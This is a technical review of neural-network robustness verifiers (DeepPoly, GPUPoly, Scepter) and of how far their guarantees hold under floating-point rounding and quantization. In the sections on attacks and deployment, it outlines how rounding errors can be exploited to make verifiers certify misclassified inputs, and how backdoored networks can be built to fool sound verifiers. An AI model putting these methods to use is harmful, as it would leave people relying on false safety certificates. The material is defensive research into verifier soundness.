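x5 ≤ x2 + 1 and x6 ≤ 1 − x2.

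Both inequalities hold for all inputs between −1 and 1, and adding them gives the exact bound, x5 + x6 ≤ 2. A fast algorithm based on such inequalities proved more than the best possible method that treats neurons one at a time.

Branch and bound also solves the example. Splitting both ReLUs gives four cases. In each case, x5 + x6 is linear (2x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0) and never exceeds 2. Combining fast bounds with splitting has been very successful in practice, as the competition results of α,β-CROWN show. *Beta-CROWN* notes that CROWN and DeepPoly can't improve their bounds given more time. A verifier that splits can use that time to examine more cases.

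### Can a different network avoid the loss?

Many networks compute the same function, and a verifier may lose less precision on some than on others. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute, have at least one ReLU network that a given method can analyze without loss. Earlier work had shown that interval arithmetic fails on some convex functions of this kind, even with just one input. Baader and colleagues proved that tighter relaxations can handle a larger class of functions with one input. For some functions, these relaxations also allow exponentially more networks to be analyzed without loss.

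With several inputs, even the triangle is not enough. The class of convex functions that never decrease when an input increases contains functions for which no ReLU network gives an exact analysis. The maximum of two numbers is a simple member of this class. A network can compute it as x2 + max(0, x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is at most 1, but the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5. The more symmetrical formula

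½(x1 + x2) + ½·max(0, x1 − x2) + ½·max(0, x2 − x1)

also gives 1.5. The theorem requires the network to compute the function exactly and the analysis to lose nothing. It therefore doesn't say how large the loss has to be, or whether a network that only approximates the function could do better.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that methods using inequalities over several neurons are also incomplete for general ReLU networks, a limit they call a universal convex barrier. But they found two ways to make these methods complete. One is to add a polynomial number of suitably designed ReLUs to the network. The other is to divide the input region into convex pieces and analyze each one separately. Single-neuron methods remain incomplete when ReLUs are added, and they require more pieces when the region is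 divided.

These results don't make complete verification fast. The problem is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, at least one step (designing the extra neurons, finding the inequalities or going through the pieces) must take more than polynomial time on the hardest networks.

The Fast-Lin paper proves that even approximate answers can be hard to guarantee for L1 perturbations, whose size is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Let r0 be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and let r be the size that a verifier proves harmless. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee that r0/r stays below (1 − o(1))·ln n for every network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. This is a worst-case result, so a fast verifier may still be precise on particular networks.

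## GPUPoly and Scepter: running DeepPoly on much larger networks

The original DeepPoly program needed about 41 hours to analyze a single image on the 558,000-neuron network that Zhong and colleagues tested. Two programs have since made the same analysis much faster. ETH Zurich researchers wrote GPUPoly, which runs on graphics processors, and presented it at the MLSys conference in 2021. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Scepter, which generates a separate program for each network architecture. Its first author is Avaljot Singh of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Gagandeep Singh, the first author of the DeepZ and DeepPoly papers, now leads research there and worked on both programs.

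### ERAN, the public toolkit

The SRI Lab distributes its verifiers in ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks, under the open-source Apache licence. A user supplies a trained network, a perturbation size and the name of a domain. ERAN then runs DeepZ, DeepPoly or GPUPoly, or one of the slower versions that tighten their bounds with exact solvers and inequalities over several neurons. It accepts fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling. It handles L∞ perturbations, rotations and other geometric changes, and deformations that move pixels a short distance instead of changing their values. With DeepZ, users can also supply their own zonotope as the input region.

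For each image, ERAN prints "Verified safe", "Verified unsafe" or "Failed". When a proof fails, ERAN searches the region for an adversarial example, so it can sometimes disprove robustness, which the domains alone can't do. The package also includes 66 trained networks with 110 to 967,000 units. Many later experiments use these networks, including the Scepter experiments.

### Why convolutional layers need so much memory

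Back-substitution rewrites a neuron's bounds in terms of earlier and earlier layers. For a whole layer, the coefficients form a matrix with one row for each neuron in that layer and one column for each neuron in the layer the substitution has reached. If each layer has 32 channels of 32×32 values, or 32,768 neurons, the matrix has about 1.07 billion entries and takes up 4.3 GB at four bytes per entry. DeepPoly needs one matrix for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds, and each step must hold both the old and new pairs in memory. The four matrices take up about 17 GB, more than the 16 GB on the graphics card that Müller and colleagues used for GPUPoly.

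Most of these entries are zero, because a convolutional neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer. Standard GPU libraries still store and multiply the zeros, and Müller and colleagues report that verifiers built on them ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons. The original DeepPoly program stores only the non-zero coefficients, each with the index of its neuron. This saves memory on a CPU, but a GPU is fast only when it can apply the same operation to many neighbouring numbers, which scattered entries don't allow.

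Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, also passes information backwards through a network, but it needs far less memory because it starts from a single number at the end of the network, the loss. DeepPoly has to start a new back-substitution at every layer, and a hidden convolutional layer can have thousands of times as many neurons as the output layer.

### How GPUPoly uses the network's connections

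GPUPoly works out in advance which coefficients can be non-zero. Müller and colleagues call the neurons of an earlier layer that can affect a given neuron its *dependence set*. In a convolutional network, this set is a block that is W neurons wide and W neurons high and includes every channel. For the neuron itself, W = 1. Going back through a layer whose filters have width f and move s positions at a time changes the width to

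(W − 1)·s + f.

In an example by Müller and colleagues, a neuron has a 3×3 filter, and the layer before it has 2×2 filters. The region the neuron depends on is 3 neurons wide one layer back and 4 wide two layers back. With two channels, the region contains 18 of the 50 neurons one layer back and 32 of the 72 neurons two layers back.

The savings are greater in larger layers. With 3×3 filters and 32,768 neurons per layer, a neuron depends on 288 neurons one layer back, 800 two layers back and 3,872 five layers back. The savings shrink as the window grows and disappear once it covers the whole layer. GPUPoly packs the coefficients of each block into a small dense matrix, which a GPU can multiply quickly. In a residual network, it substitutes through the two branches separately and adds the coefficients where the branches meet. If the result still doesn't fit in memory, GPUPoly processes the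 neurons in groups.

### Stopping when the sign is settled

GPUPoly also skips much of the back-substitution, because once a rough interval shows that a ReLU is stable, a tighter interval would not improve the ReLU's linear bounds.

GPUPoly therefore starts with interval arithmetic, which takes only O(LN²) operations for L layers of N neurons, compared with O(L²N³) for DeepPoly. It then back-substitutes only for neurons whose intervals include both negative and positive values. During back-substitution, it regularly recomputes their numerical bounds and drops each neuron once its sign is known. After each ReLU layer, it uses the improved bounds to update the intervals of later layers. Müller and colleagues state that the results are the same as DeepPoly's.

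The time saved depends on how many ReLUs the intervals can prove always active or always inactive, which in turn depends on how the network was trained. The table compares median times per image for the original DeepPoly on a 14-core processor and for GPUPoly on an Nvidia V100 graphics card. Verified robustness is the share of correctly classified test images that GPUPoly proves robust.

| Dataset | Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Verified robustness | DeepPoly | GPUPoly | Speedup |
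|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6×500 | 3,010 | normal | 8/255 | 74% | 8.3 s | 9.1 ms | 900× |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,000 | normal | 8/255 | 90% | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000× |
| CIFAR-10 | 6×500 | 3,010 | normal | 1/500 | 81% | 15 s | 8.0 ms | 1,900× |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 48,000 | DiffAI | 0.3 | 91% | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000× |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 62,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 58% | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000× |
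| CIFAR-10 | ConvLarge | 230,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 61% | 309 s | 4.5 ms | 68,000× |

The graphics card accounts for part of every speedup, but it doesn't explain why the speedups are so much larger on the DiffAI networks. DiffAI training keeps intervals narrow, so interval arithmetic alone can determine the sign of most ReLU inputs. Verified robustness on ConvBig at ε = 0.3 is also higher, at 91% compared with 43% in 2019. This increase almost certainly comes from different network weights, because GPUPoly is no more precise than DeepPoly.

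Early stopping helps least on networks trained with PGD attacks. In a poster on GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues list these networks as an exception, on which GPUPoly takes as long as DeepPoly. They probably mean DeepPoly with full back-substitution on the same GPU, since their paper reports speedups of at least 190 times over the CPU version. Singh and colleagues later found the same pattern. On an 18-layer residual network trained with DiffAI, early stopping cut GPUPoly's time per image from 97 to 0.22 seconds. On the same architecture trained with PGD, it cut the time only from 99 to 36 seconds, although the perturbation was 25 times smaller.

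The largest network Müller and colleagues tested was ResNet34, a residual network with 34 layers and 967,000 neurons, trained with DiffAI. GPUPoly could prove robustness on it in about 34.5 milliseconds.

They also compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, which is faster but less precise. CROWN-IBP took less than a millisecond per image on every network, but it proved robustness for no images on the three normally trained ones. On one of these, the MNIST 6×500 network, GPUPoly proved robustness for 7,291 of the 9,844 correctly classified images. On most of the networks trained with CROWN-IBP's own bounds, GPUPoly verified only slightly more images than CROWN-IBP. On one of them, it verified 9,338 images at ε = 0.3, and CROWN-IBP verified 9,332. GPUPoly's extra precision is therefore most useful on networks that were not trained to be verified by a simpler method.

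### ConstraintFlow and Neuton: from a rule to a program

GPUPoly's developers wrote and optimized its GPU code by hand for one domain. A researcher designing a new domain would have to repeat that work. Gagandeep Singh's group in Illinois has tried to automate this work, starting with ConstraintFlow, a programming language for describing abstract domains.

In ConstraintFlow, a researcher writes the rule for a single neuron, much as it would appear in a paper. The language has data types for ordinary numbers and for linear expressions over neurons (as in DeepPoly) or noise symbols (as in DeepZ). Its `traverse` operation walks through the network and replaces each neuron in an expression with a bound, which is how DeepPoly's back-substitution works. DeepPoly takes about 20 lines to describe in full. Researchers can check automatically whether such rules are sound, but ConstraintFlow on its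 own can't run them on a real network.

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* introduced Neuton, which turns these descriptions into programs that process whole layers as tensors (arrays of numbers). The translation is difficult because a rule that is clear for one neuron can be ambiguous for a layer. Suppose a program multiplies the list (10, 100) by a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). If each number in the list multiplies a row, the resulting rows are (10, 20) and (300, 400). If each number multiplies a column, the resulting rows are (10, 200) and (30, 400). Standard libraries use a fixed default and give no error when it is wrong. Neuton tracks what each dimension represents and uses this to resolve the ambiguity.

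Neuton also stores its tensors in blocks that follow the network's layers. It leaves out blocks that contain only zeros and stores a convolution's repeated weights only once. Without this format and a set of rules that simplify common calculations, its programs were 30 times slower on average.

The Illinois group tested Neuton with eight analyses on 32 networks. Two of the analyses had been described but never run, and two were new. One of the new ones, SkipPoly, was as precise as DeepPoly on all 32 networks and at least as fast on half of them.

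### Scepter: doing the layout work once

Neuton's programs accept any network, so during each run the CPU has to determine how to store every intermediate result while the GPU waits. These storage choices depend on how the neurons connect, not on the numerical values, so they are the same for every image. Scepter makes them only once for each architecture.

Singh and colleagues explain this with a small network that has seven inputs. A convolution of width 3 produces five values h0 to h4, a ReLU follows, and another convolution of width 3 produces three outputs. Let w0, w1 and w2 be the weights of the last convolution, all non-negative, and let λj·hj be the lower line for the j-th ReLU. Substituting the lines gives the lower bounds

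output 0 ≥ w0λ0·h0 + w1λ1·h1 + w2λ2·h2,
output 1 ≥ w0λ1·h1 + w1λ2·h2 + w2λ3·h3,

and a similar one for output 2. Before this step, all three outputs used the same three weights, so the program could store them once. Now it needs nine separate coefficients, but each output still depends on three neighbouring values. After the next substitution, each output depends on five neighbouring inputs. Scepter can work all of this out without knowing a single weight or slope.

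It therefore goes through the analysis once without numbers, recording the layout of every intermediate result and the arithmetic to perform later. The resulting program works for any weights, image and perturbation size, as long as the architecture and batch size stay the same.

Back-substitution was an obstacle because Neuton selects the next neurons to replace by checking which coefficients are non-zero. Scepter follows the network's connections instead. It sometimes replaces a neuron whose coefficient is zero, but that doesn't change the result. Singh and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, Scepter's programs compute the same bounds as the originals.

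With the layout fixed, the GPU rarely has to wait. In the DeepPoly runs, Neuton copied data from the GPU back to the processor a median of 127 times per batch, compared with zero for Scepter. On ten networks, fixing the layout made Neuton's version of DeepPoly 10.6 times faster, and a standard compiler that merges small operations then made it another 1.8 times faster. Applying the same compiler directly to Neuton made the programs at least 2.2 times slower, because Neuton's decisions kept breaking the calculation into small pieces. Scepter also uses less memory because it can process groups of neurons separately and discard their large intermediate results. Its peak memory use for DeepPoly was about a third of Neuton's.

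### Speed on 44 networks

Singh and colleagues tested Scepter on 44 networks with eight analyses: intervals, CROWN-IBP, DeepZ, DeepPoly, SkipPoly, ReuseCert, ZID, and BoxPoly, their name for DeepPoly with early stopping. They used an Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory and limited each run to 1,000 seconds.

Scepter ran DeepPoly on the GPU an average of 6.57 times faster than GPUPoly, 5.69 times faster than auto_LiRPA and 30.7 times faster than Neuton. Each figure is a geometric mean over the networks that both programs completed. Its speedup over auto_LiRPA fell from 8.5 times on networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons to just under 2 times on those with 100,000 to a million. This makes sense if arithmetic takes up most of the time on large networks, since Scepter mainly removes the work between arithmetic operations.

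The 6.57 figure is for GPUPoly without early stopping, one of its main optimizations. When both programs stopped early, Scepter was 3.54 times faster. GPUPoly also does extra arithmetic to account for rounding errors.

In tests on the 42 smaller networks using four CPU cores, Scepter was 87.4 times faster than ERAN for DeepPoly and 522 times faster for DeepZ. It was only about twice as fast as auto_LiRPA for DeepPoly on the same hardware, so other software already provided most of the speedup over ERAN.

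### Finishing an analysis and proving robustness

Scepter completed DeepPoly on two networks, ResNet50 and VGG-16, that were too large for every other DeepPoly program in the comparison. ResNet50 has 2.94 million neurons and classifies CIFAR-10 images, while VGG-16 has 13.6 million and classifies larger ImageNet images. The largest network any other program completed with full back-substitution was ResNet34. The table gives the time per image.

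| Network | Neurons | GPUPoly, full | GPUPoly, early stopping | Scepter, full | Scepter, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 (DiffAI) | 968,000 | 492 s | 0.41 s | 45 s | 0.30 s |
| ResNet50 (PGD) | 2.94 million | not completed | 664 s | 190 s | 99 s |
| VGG-16 | 13.6 million | not completed | not completed | 909 s | 509 s |

GPUPoly completed ResNet50 with early stopping, so VGG-16 was the only network it could not complete in any mode. Scepter finished VGG-16 close to the time limit, and a slightly slower program would have failed. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16. Singh and colleagues also report that Scepter handled networks up to 153 times as large as other programs could, but that figure is for SkipPoly, for which Neuton was the only competitor.

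A verifier can complete an analysis by computing bounds for the outputs, but those bounds may be too loose to prove anything. In the GPUPoly experiments, CROWN-IBP completed its analysis of 9,844 MNIST images without proving robustness for any of them. Singh and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both" large networks, but they report only running times for these networks, not how many images it proved robust.

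The perturbations were also tiny, with ε = 0.00004 for ResNet50 and 0.000075 for VGG-16. One colour step in an ordinary image file is about 98 times the first and 52 times the second. Smaller perturbations are easier to verify. These runs show that DeepPoly can process networks of this size, but not that it can prove robustness to changes an attacker could store in an ordinary image.

An experiment with much smaller networks gives clearer evidence that speed can lead to more proofs. If a verifier splits the input region after a failed proof, Scepter can use the same program for every part. Singh and colleagues applied this splitting procedure to 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone. With Scepter, the procedure proved all 80, each within 19 seconds. With auto_LiRPA computing the same kind of bounds, it proved 12 within 25 seconds and timed out on the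 other 68. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million regions per second.

On 36 safety problems for other control systems, the difference was much smaller. The procedure solved 33 with Scepter and 32 with auto_LiRPA, although Scepter was 3.4 times faster on those that both solved.

### Why researchers still choose DeepZ and boxes

DeepPoly can still be too slow when a task requires very many proofs. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (August 2026), Das, Ugare and colleagues examined a way to reuse work between related proofs. The verifier finds a box around the values in a hidden layer and proves that every point in it leads to the correct label. If the shape for a later proof falls inside this box at that layer, the verifier can stop there. Das and colleagues ran their main experiments with DeepZ and boxes because DeepPoly was impractically slow at the scale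 they needed.

Das and colleagues studied attacks that change up to three pixels to any values. An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to check one at a time. But a proof that covers changes to a larger set of pixels also covers every set of three inside it. A program called CoVerD therefore chooses larger sets, some with 100 pixels or more, that together include every possible set of three. Das and colleagues took up to 75,000 of these larger sets for each of ten images, which gave 750,000 proofs to attempt per network.

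On one fully connected MNIST network, without proof reuse, DeepZ took 79 minutes and boxes took 64. DeepPoly took between 10 and 11 hours, which is 8.08 times as long as DeepZ and 9.54 times as long as boxes. The study covered 12 networks and compared several ways of reusing proofs on each, so using DeepPoly throughout could have taken weeks.

The ratio of 8.08 comes from one network and one implementation. The task also probably favours DeepZ, because a region with 50 variable pixels starts with 50 noise symbols, compared with 784 for an L∞ region. DeepPoly's back-substitution takes about the same time in both cases.

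With Scepter on a GPU, DeepPoly was faster than DeepZ on large convolutional networks, the type on which it had been slower in 2019. On the 18-layer residual network, DeepPoly took 8 seconds and DeepZ took 21. Scepter fixes the layout before it knows which ReLUs are stable, so it probably has to reserve a noise symbol for every ReLU, which would slow DeepZ down. Consistent with this, DeepZ took almost the same time on that architecture whether the network was trained with DiffAI or PGD.

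A simpler domain can sometimes prove more properties. On the MNIST network that Das and colleagues used for the timing test, boxes proved 91.7% of the properties and DeepZ proved 89.9%. The network had been trained for provable robustness, which may have kept its intervals narrow. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, DeepZ proved 58% and boxes only 16%.

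## Floating-point arithmetic: how far the soundness claim holds

The rules for DeepZ and DeepPoly described so far assume real arithmetic, in which numbers have unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Networks commonly run in float32, which keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits), or float64, which keeps 53 (about 16). DeepZ and DeepPoly allow for rounding, but most verifiers don't. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

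### Two places where rounding matters

Between 2^24 (16,777,216) and 2^25, float32 can represent only even integers. This is enough to break a correct proof about a very small network. The network takes an input x between 0.5 and 1. Its only hidden neuron computes h = x + 16,777,216, which is always positive, so the ReLU is stable. The two output scores are A = h − 16,777,216 and B = 0.25.

In real arithmetic, A equals x, so it is at least 0.5 and always greater than B. In float32, x + 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216 for every x in the region. A is then 0, so the network predicts B every time.

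Rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations can also make its bounds invalid. Suppose it adds 16,777,218 and 1 to find a lower bound. The exact sum is 16,777,219, but ordinary float32 rounding gives 16,777,220, which is too high to be a valid lower bound. Rounding down to 16,777,218 would have been safe.

To be sound, a verifier must allow for the network's rounding errors as well as its own. If DeepPoly's back-substitution replaces h in the formula for A, the two large constants cancel exactly and leave A ≥ 0.5. The verifier has made no rounding error, but the bound is false for the network as it runs in float32.

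### How DeepZ and DeepPoly allow for rounding

Both verifiers use a method that Antoine Miné published in 2004 for analyzing ordinary floating-point programs. It replaces each coefficient with a narrow interval. In DeepZ, a neuron's formula becomes

x = [α0, β0] + [α1, β1]·ε1 + … + [αp, βp]·εp.

DeepZ rounds the lower end of each interval it calculates down and the upper end up. For an unstable ReLU with inputs between −1 and 2, the slope λ is 2/3, which has no exact binary representation. In float32, the interval for λ would run from 0.66666663 to 0.66666669. Singh and colleagues also add small error terms, because the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions.

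DeepPoly stores intervals in its linear bounds in the same way. Its lower line for an unstable ReLU has slope 0 or 1, both of which are exact, so only the upper line needs rounding. Sigmoid and tanh need an extra check because rounding can tilt a bounding line across the curve when the input interval is very narrow. DeepPoly detects this and uses the plain output interval instead.

Interval coefficients also affect back-substitution, which chooses between a variable's lower and upper linear bounds according to the sign of its coefficient. If the coefficient is an interval [w−, w+] that includes both negative and positive values, DeepPoly computes a lower bound by replacing the whole term with a constant, the smallest product of a value in [w−, w+] and a value in the variable's numerical interval.

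For example, suppose the coefficient lies between −10^−16 and 2·10^−16 and the variable lies between −1 and 3. The smallest possible product is −3·10^−16, so DeepPoly uses this constant. Doing so loses the relation between this variable and earlier ones, but the loss is negligible when the coefficient's interval is this narrow.

### What the guarantee covers

Singh and colleagues define DeepPoly's shapes as sets of floating-point values. A successful proof therefore means that the network, if run as the analysis assumes, gives the same label to every floating-point input in the region.

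DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding errors on the assumption that the network calculates each weighted sum directly, as a sum of products, as Jia and Rinard (2020) note in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. Some software uses faster methods, such as Winograd convolution, which rearranges the calculation and produces different rounding errors. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

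The number format matters too. According to Murray, GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly, allows for the network's rounding by widening every product in its calculation by one unit in the last place, the gap to the next floating-point number. In float32, this would lower the product 1 × 16,777,216 to 16,777,215. The lower bound on A in the small network would then fall from 0.5 to about −0.5, and the false proof would fail.

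The size of this unit depends on the floating-point format GPUPoly uses. A float64 analysis covers a network running in float64, and a float32 analysis covers one running in float32. ERAN always passes float64 data to GPUPoly, so its proofs apply to float64 execution but not to the same network deployed in float32.

The SRI Lab states that ERAN is sound under floating-point arithmetic except for the linear and mixed-integer programming solver in RefineZono and RefinePoly, the versions that tighten DeepZ's and DeepPoly's bounds. Such solvers normally use floating-point numbers without rounding their results in a safe direction, so the floating-point guarantee does not cover these versions.

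### Attacks on other verifiers

Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors without changing the network. Their target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver. The attack has three steps:

1. It darkens an image until MIPVerify can only just prove robustness. Darkening it by a further factor of about 10^−7 would make the proof fail.
2. It uses MIPVerify to find an image in the region that the network almost misclassifies.
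3. It makes random changes of about 10^−7 to this image until rounding errors tip the network into giving another label.

Tests of the attack used 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, each with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution was the most vulnerable, with 32 successes in 64 attempts.

The same attack failed against CROWN, which computes almost the same bounds as DeepPoly but doesn't account for rounding errors. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and for none of the darkened ones. The attack failed because CROWN's bounds happen to be too loose to prove robustness so close to a misclassification.

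That protection disappeared when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves. They built one in which a neuron is always off in exact arithmetic, but only by a small margin, and compared its output with a constant score of 10^−7. CROWN proved that the neuron stays off and certified the network as robust. But rounding errors in the running network could turn the neuron on, and the attack found misclassified inputs for all five implementations. Jia and Rinard didn't attack DeepZ or DeepPoly.

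Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also designed networks that a complete verifier wrongly declares robust, even though a trigger input changes their label. The attack exploits numerical errors in the mixed-integer solver, so it doesn't work against verifiers that propagate safely rounded bounds.

### When the deployed network calculates differently

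Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, two of whom had worked on that attack, found a way to mislead those verifiers as well. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes between enclosing a network's exact output and enclosing the output that a particular machine computes. The three researchers built networks with hidden backdoors that are triggered by the machine instead of the input. Such a network can behave correctly in one environment and swap its labels in another that adds numbers in a different order or with a different precision. According to Szász and colleagues, these networks provably mislead every sound verifier they know of.

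A network's output can depend on the order in which a machine adds numbers. If a float32 program calculates 16,777,216 + x − 16,777,216 from left to right, with x between 0.5 and 1, the result is 0. If it combines the two large numbers first, the result is x. Later layers can use this difference to switch between different behaviors. A verifier that combines the large numbers first will conclude that the result is at least 0.5, even if it rounds safely, but this bound is false on a machine that calculates from left to right.

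GPUPoly's developers say that its proofs hold for any order of addition, and Murray takes this claim as given. Its widened products cover this three-number sum, but they can fail on longer ones. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, eight ones and −16,777,216. From left to right in float32, every 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. If a float32 analysis combines the large numbers first, it gets the exact sum, 8, and widening the large numbers lowers this by only about 3. The lower bound is then about 5, which excludes the 0 that left-to-right addition gives. If GPUPoly's rule works as Murray describes, the claim can't hold for every network.

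### How often rounding matters in practice

Murray measured how vulnerable ordinary networks are by attacking a verifier that calculates with exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors of its own. He had helped develop this verifier, and its developers have formally proved it correct for real arithmetic. It uses a Lipschitz constant L to bound changes in the margin, which is the difference between the highest score and another label's score. Moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d, so the network is robust to perturbations of size ε if the margin for every other label exceeds L·ε. Distances are Euclidean (L2), so the region of allowed inputs is a ball instead of a box.

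Murray found 30 false proofs on each of three float32 networks run in the ordinary way, one each for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. But these proofs involved perturbations of only about 4·10^−8 to 2·10^−6. His search found none when it used both the usual perturbation sizes and pixel values that an ordinary image file can store.

Murray then changed the MNIST network's weights, adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to subtract its effect, much as in the small network above. Its accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still declared it robust on 9,549 test images. For 24 of these, he found an ordinary image within the permitted distance that the network labelled differently. Similar changes produced false proofs for 204 Fashion MNIST images and 370 CIFAR-10 images.

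Rounding therefore matters most when an untrusted person supplies the network. Murray's search found no evidence that false proofs are common on the unmodified networks at normal perturbation sizes, though it could have missed some.

### What float32 soundness costs

Murray's solution is to subtract the possible rounding error from the margin. His new verifier proves robustness if

computed margin − L·ε − (E_centre + E_region) > 0

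for every other label. E_centre limits the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E_region limits it anywhere in the region. In its standard mode, the verifier uses worst-case estimates of both. In a more precise mode, it also runs the network in float64 and uses the measurements to tighten them.

Murray compared this method with GPUPoly on five fully connected image classifiers. Three were the networks above, and the other two classify handwritten characters from the EMNIST dataset, one into 62 classes (ByClass) and the other into 47 (Balanced). GPUPoly had an easier problem because the L∞ region it had to verify fits inside Murray's L2 ball.

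When accounting for rounding in float64, each tool proved exactly the same images robust as it did in real arithmetic. The table gives the results for float32, using Murray's more precise mode. The figures are percentages of all test images, and they count an image only if the network classifies it correctly and the tool proves it robust.

| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 | DeepPoly, real arithmetic | DeepPoly, modified for float32 | GPUPoly's own float32 mode |
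|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly loses 38.3 percentage points when float32 rounding is included, and Murray's method loses 8.4. Murray's method loses 19.0 points in its standard mode, so much of its advantage comes from the measurements in float64. In float16, which keeps only 11 binary digits, neither tool proved anything on these networks.

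The losses differ because the tools add up rounding errors differently. Murray's method bounds the error of each layer as a whole and carries one number forward to the final margin. GPUPoly widens every product during back-substitution to allow for rounding, and these allowances build up across the width and depth of the network. The interval widths add even when the coefficients cancel. In float64, each allowance is about 500 million times smaller than in float32, so even the total is negligible.

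### The modified GPUPoly and the limits of the comparison

GPUPoly's own float32 mode also runs its analysis in float32, so its results reflect both the allowance for the network's rounding and the effect of rounding in the verifier's much longer calculations. To separate the two, Murray kept GPUPoly's analysis in float64 but widened each product by the rounding error of a float32 network. The modified version makes almost no allowance for float32 errors in additions and none for rounding the input, so it is not a sound float32 verifier, and its results are more favourable than they would be if it fully covered these errors.

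Murray was testing his own tool, and the choice of networks favours it. All five were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, which directly improves the quantity his method uses. This probably helps explain why his tool proved 80% on Fashion MNIST in real arithmetic while DeepPoly proved only 49%, even though DeepPoly had a smaller region to verify. Comparing each tool's float32 result with its own result in real arithmetic removes part of this bias. But the test included no convolutional networks and none with DiffAI or PGD training, so DeepPoly's losses on those could be quite different. Murray published his changes to GPUPoly in full, so others can check them.

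The results show a weakness in how GPUPoly accounts for rounding error more than in DeepPoly's linear bounds. Murray's limit on the rounding error applies however a verifier bounds the margin in real arithmetic, so a verifier could compute DeepPoly's lower bound in float64 and then subtract E_region. The result would be sound for float32 too, because E_region covers every input in the ball and DeepPoly's box lies inside that ball. This combination might preserve much more of DeepPoly's precision, but Murray reports no test of it.

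### Rounding and quantization

Quantization also makes numbers less precise, but engineers do it deliberately to make a network smaller and faster. They choose a scale s and replace each value v with an integer,

q = clamp(round(v/s) + z, lowest, highest),

where z is an optional offset and clamping moves values outside the permitted range to its nearest end. The quantized network treats q as the value s·(q − z). With s = 0.01, no offset and integers from 0 to 255, it stores 0.4567 as 46, which represents 0.46. The error is 0.0033, while storing the same number in float32 causes an error of at most about 0.000000015. Clamping can cause much larger errors. A value of 3.1 becomes 255, which represents only 2.55.

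Floating-point errors depend on the machine and the order of operations, whereas the rounding in a quantized network is part of its definition. A verifier can therefore treat it like an activation function. The zonotope method by Debbas and colleagues does this for rounding and clamping together. If a neuron's possible inputs stay within the permitted range but round to more than one integer, the rule is

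y = x + 0.5·ε_new,

because rounding to an integer changes a number by at most 0.5. If all inputs round to the same integer, the output is constant and needs no new noise symbol. The resulting bounds on the difference between the two networks don't cover floating-point errors in the original, because Debbas and colleagues treat its calculations as exact.

Quantization can also remove the floating-point problem. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a layer's inputs to multiples of s0 and its weights to multiples of s1, so that every exact weighted sum is a multiple of s0·s1. If the floating-point error is always less than half of s0·s1, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. Every machine then computes the same value, whatever order it adds the terms in.
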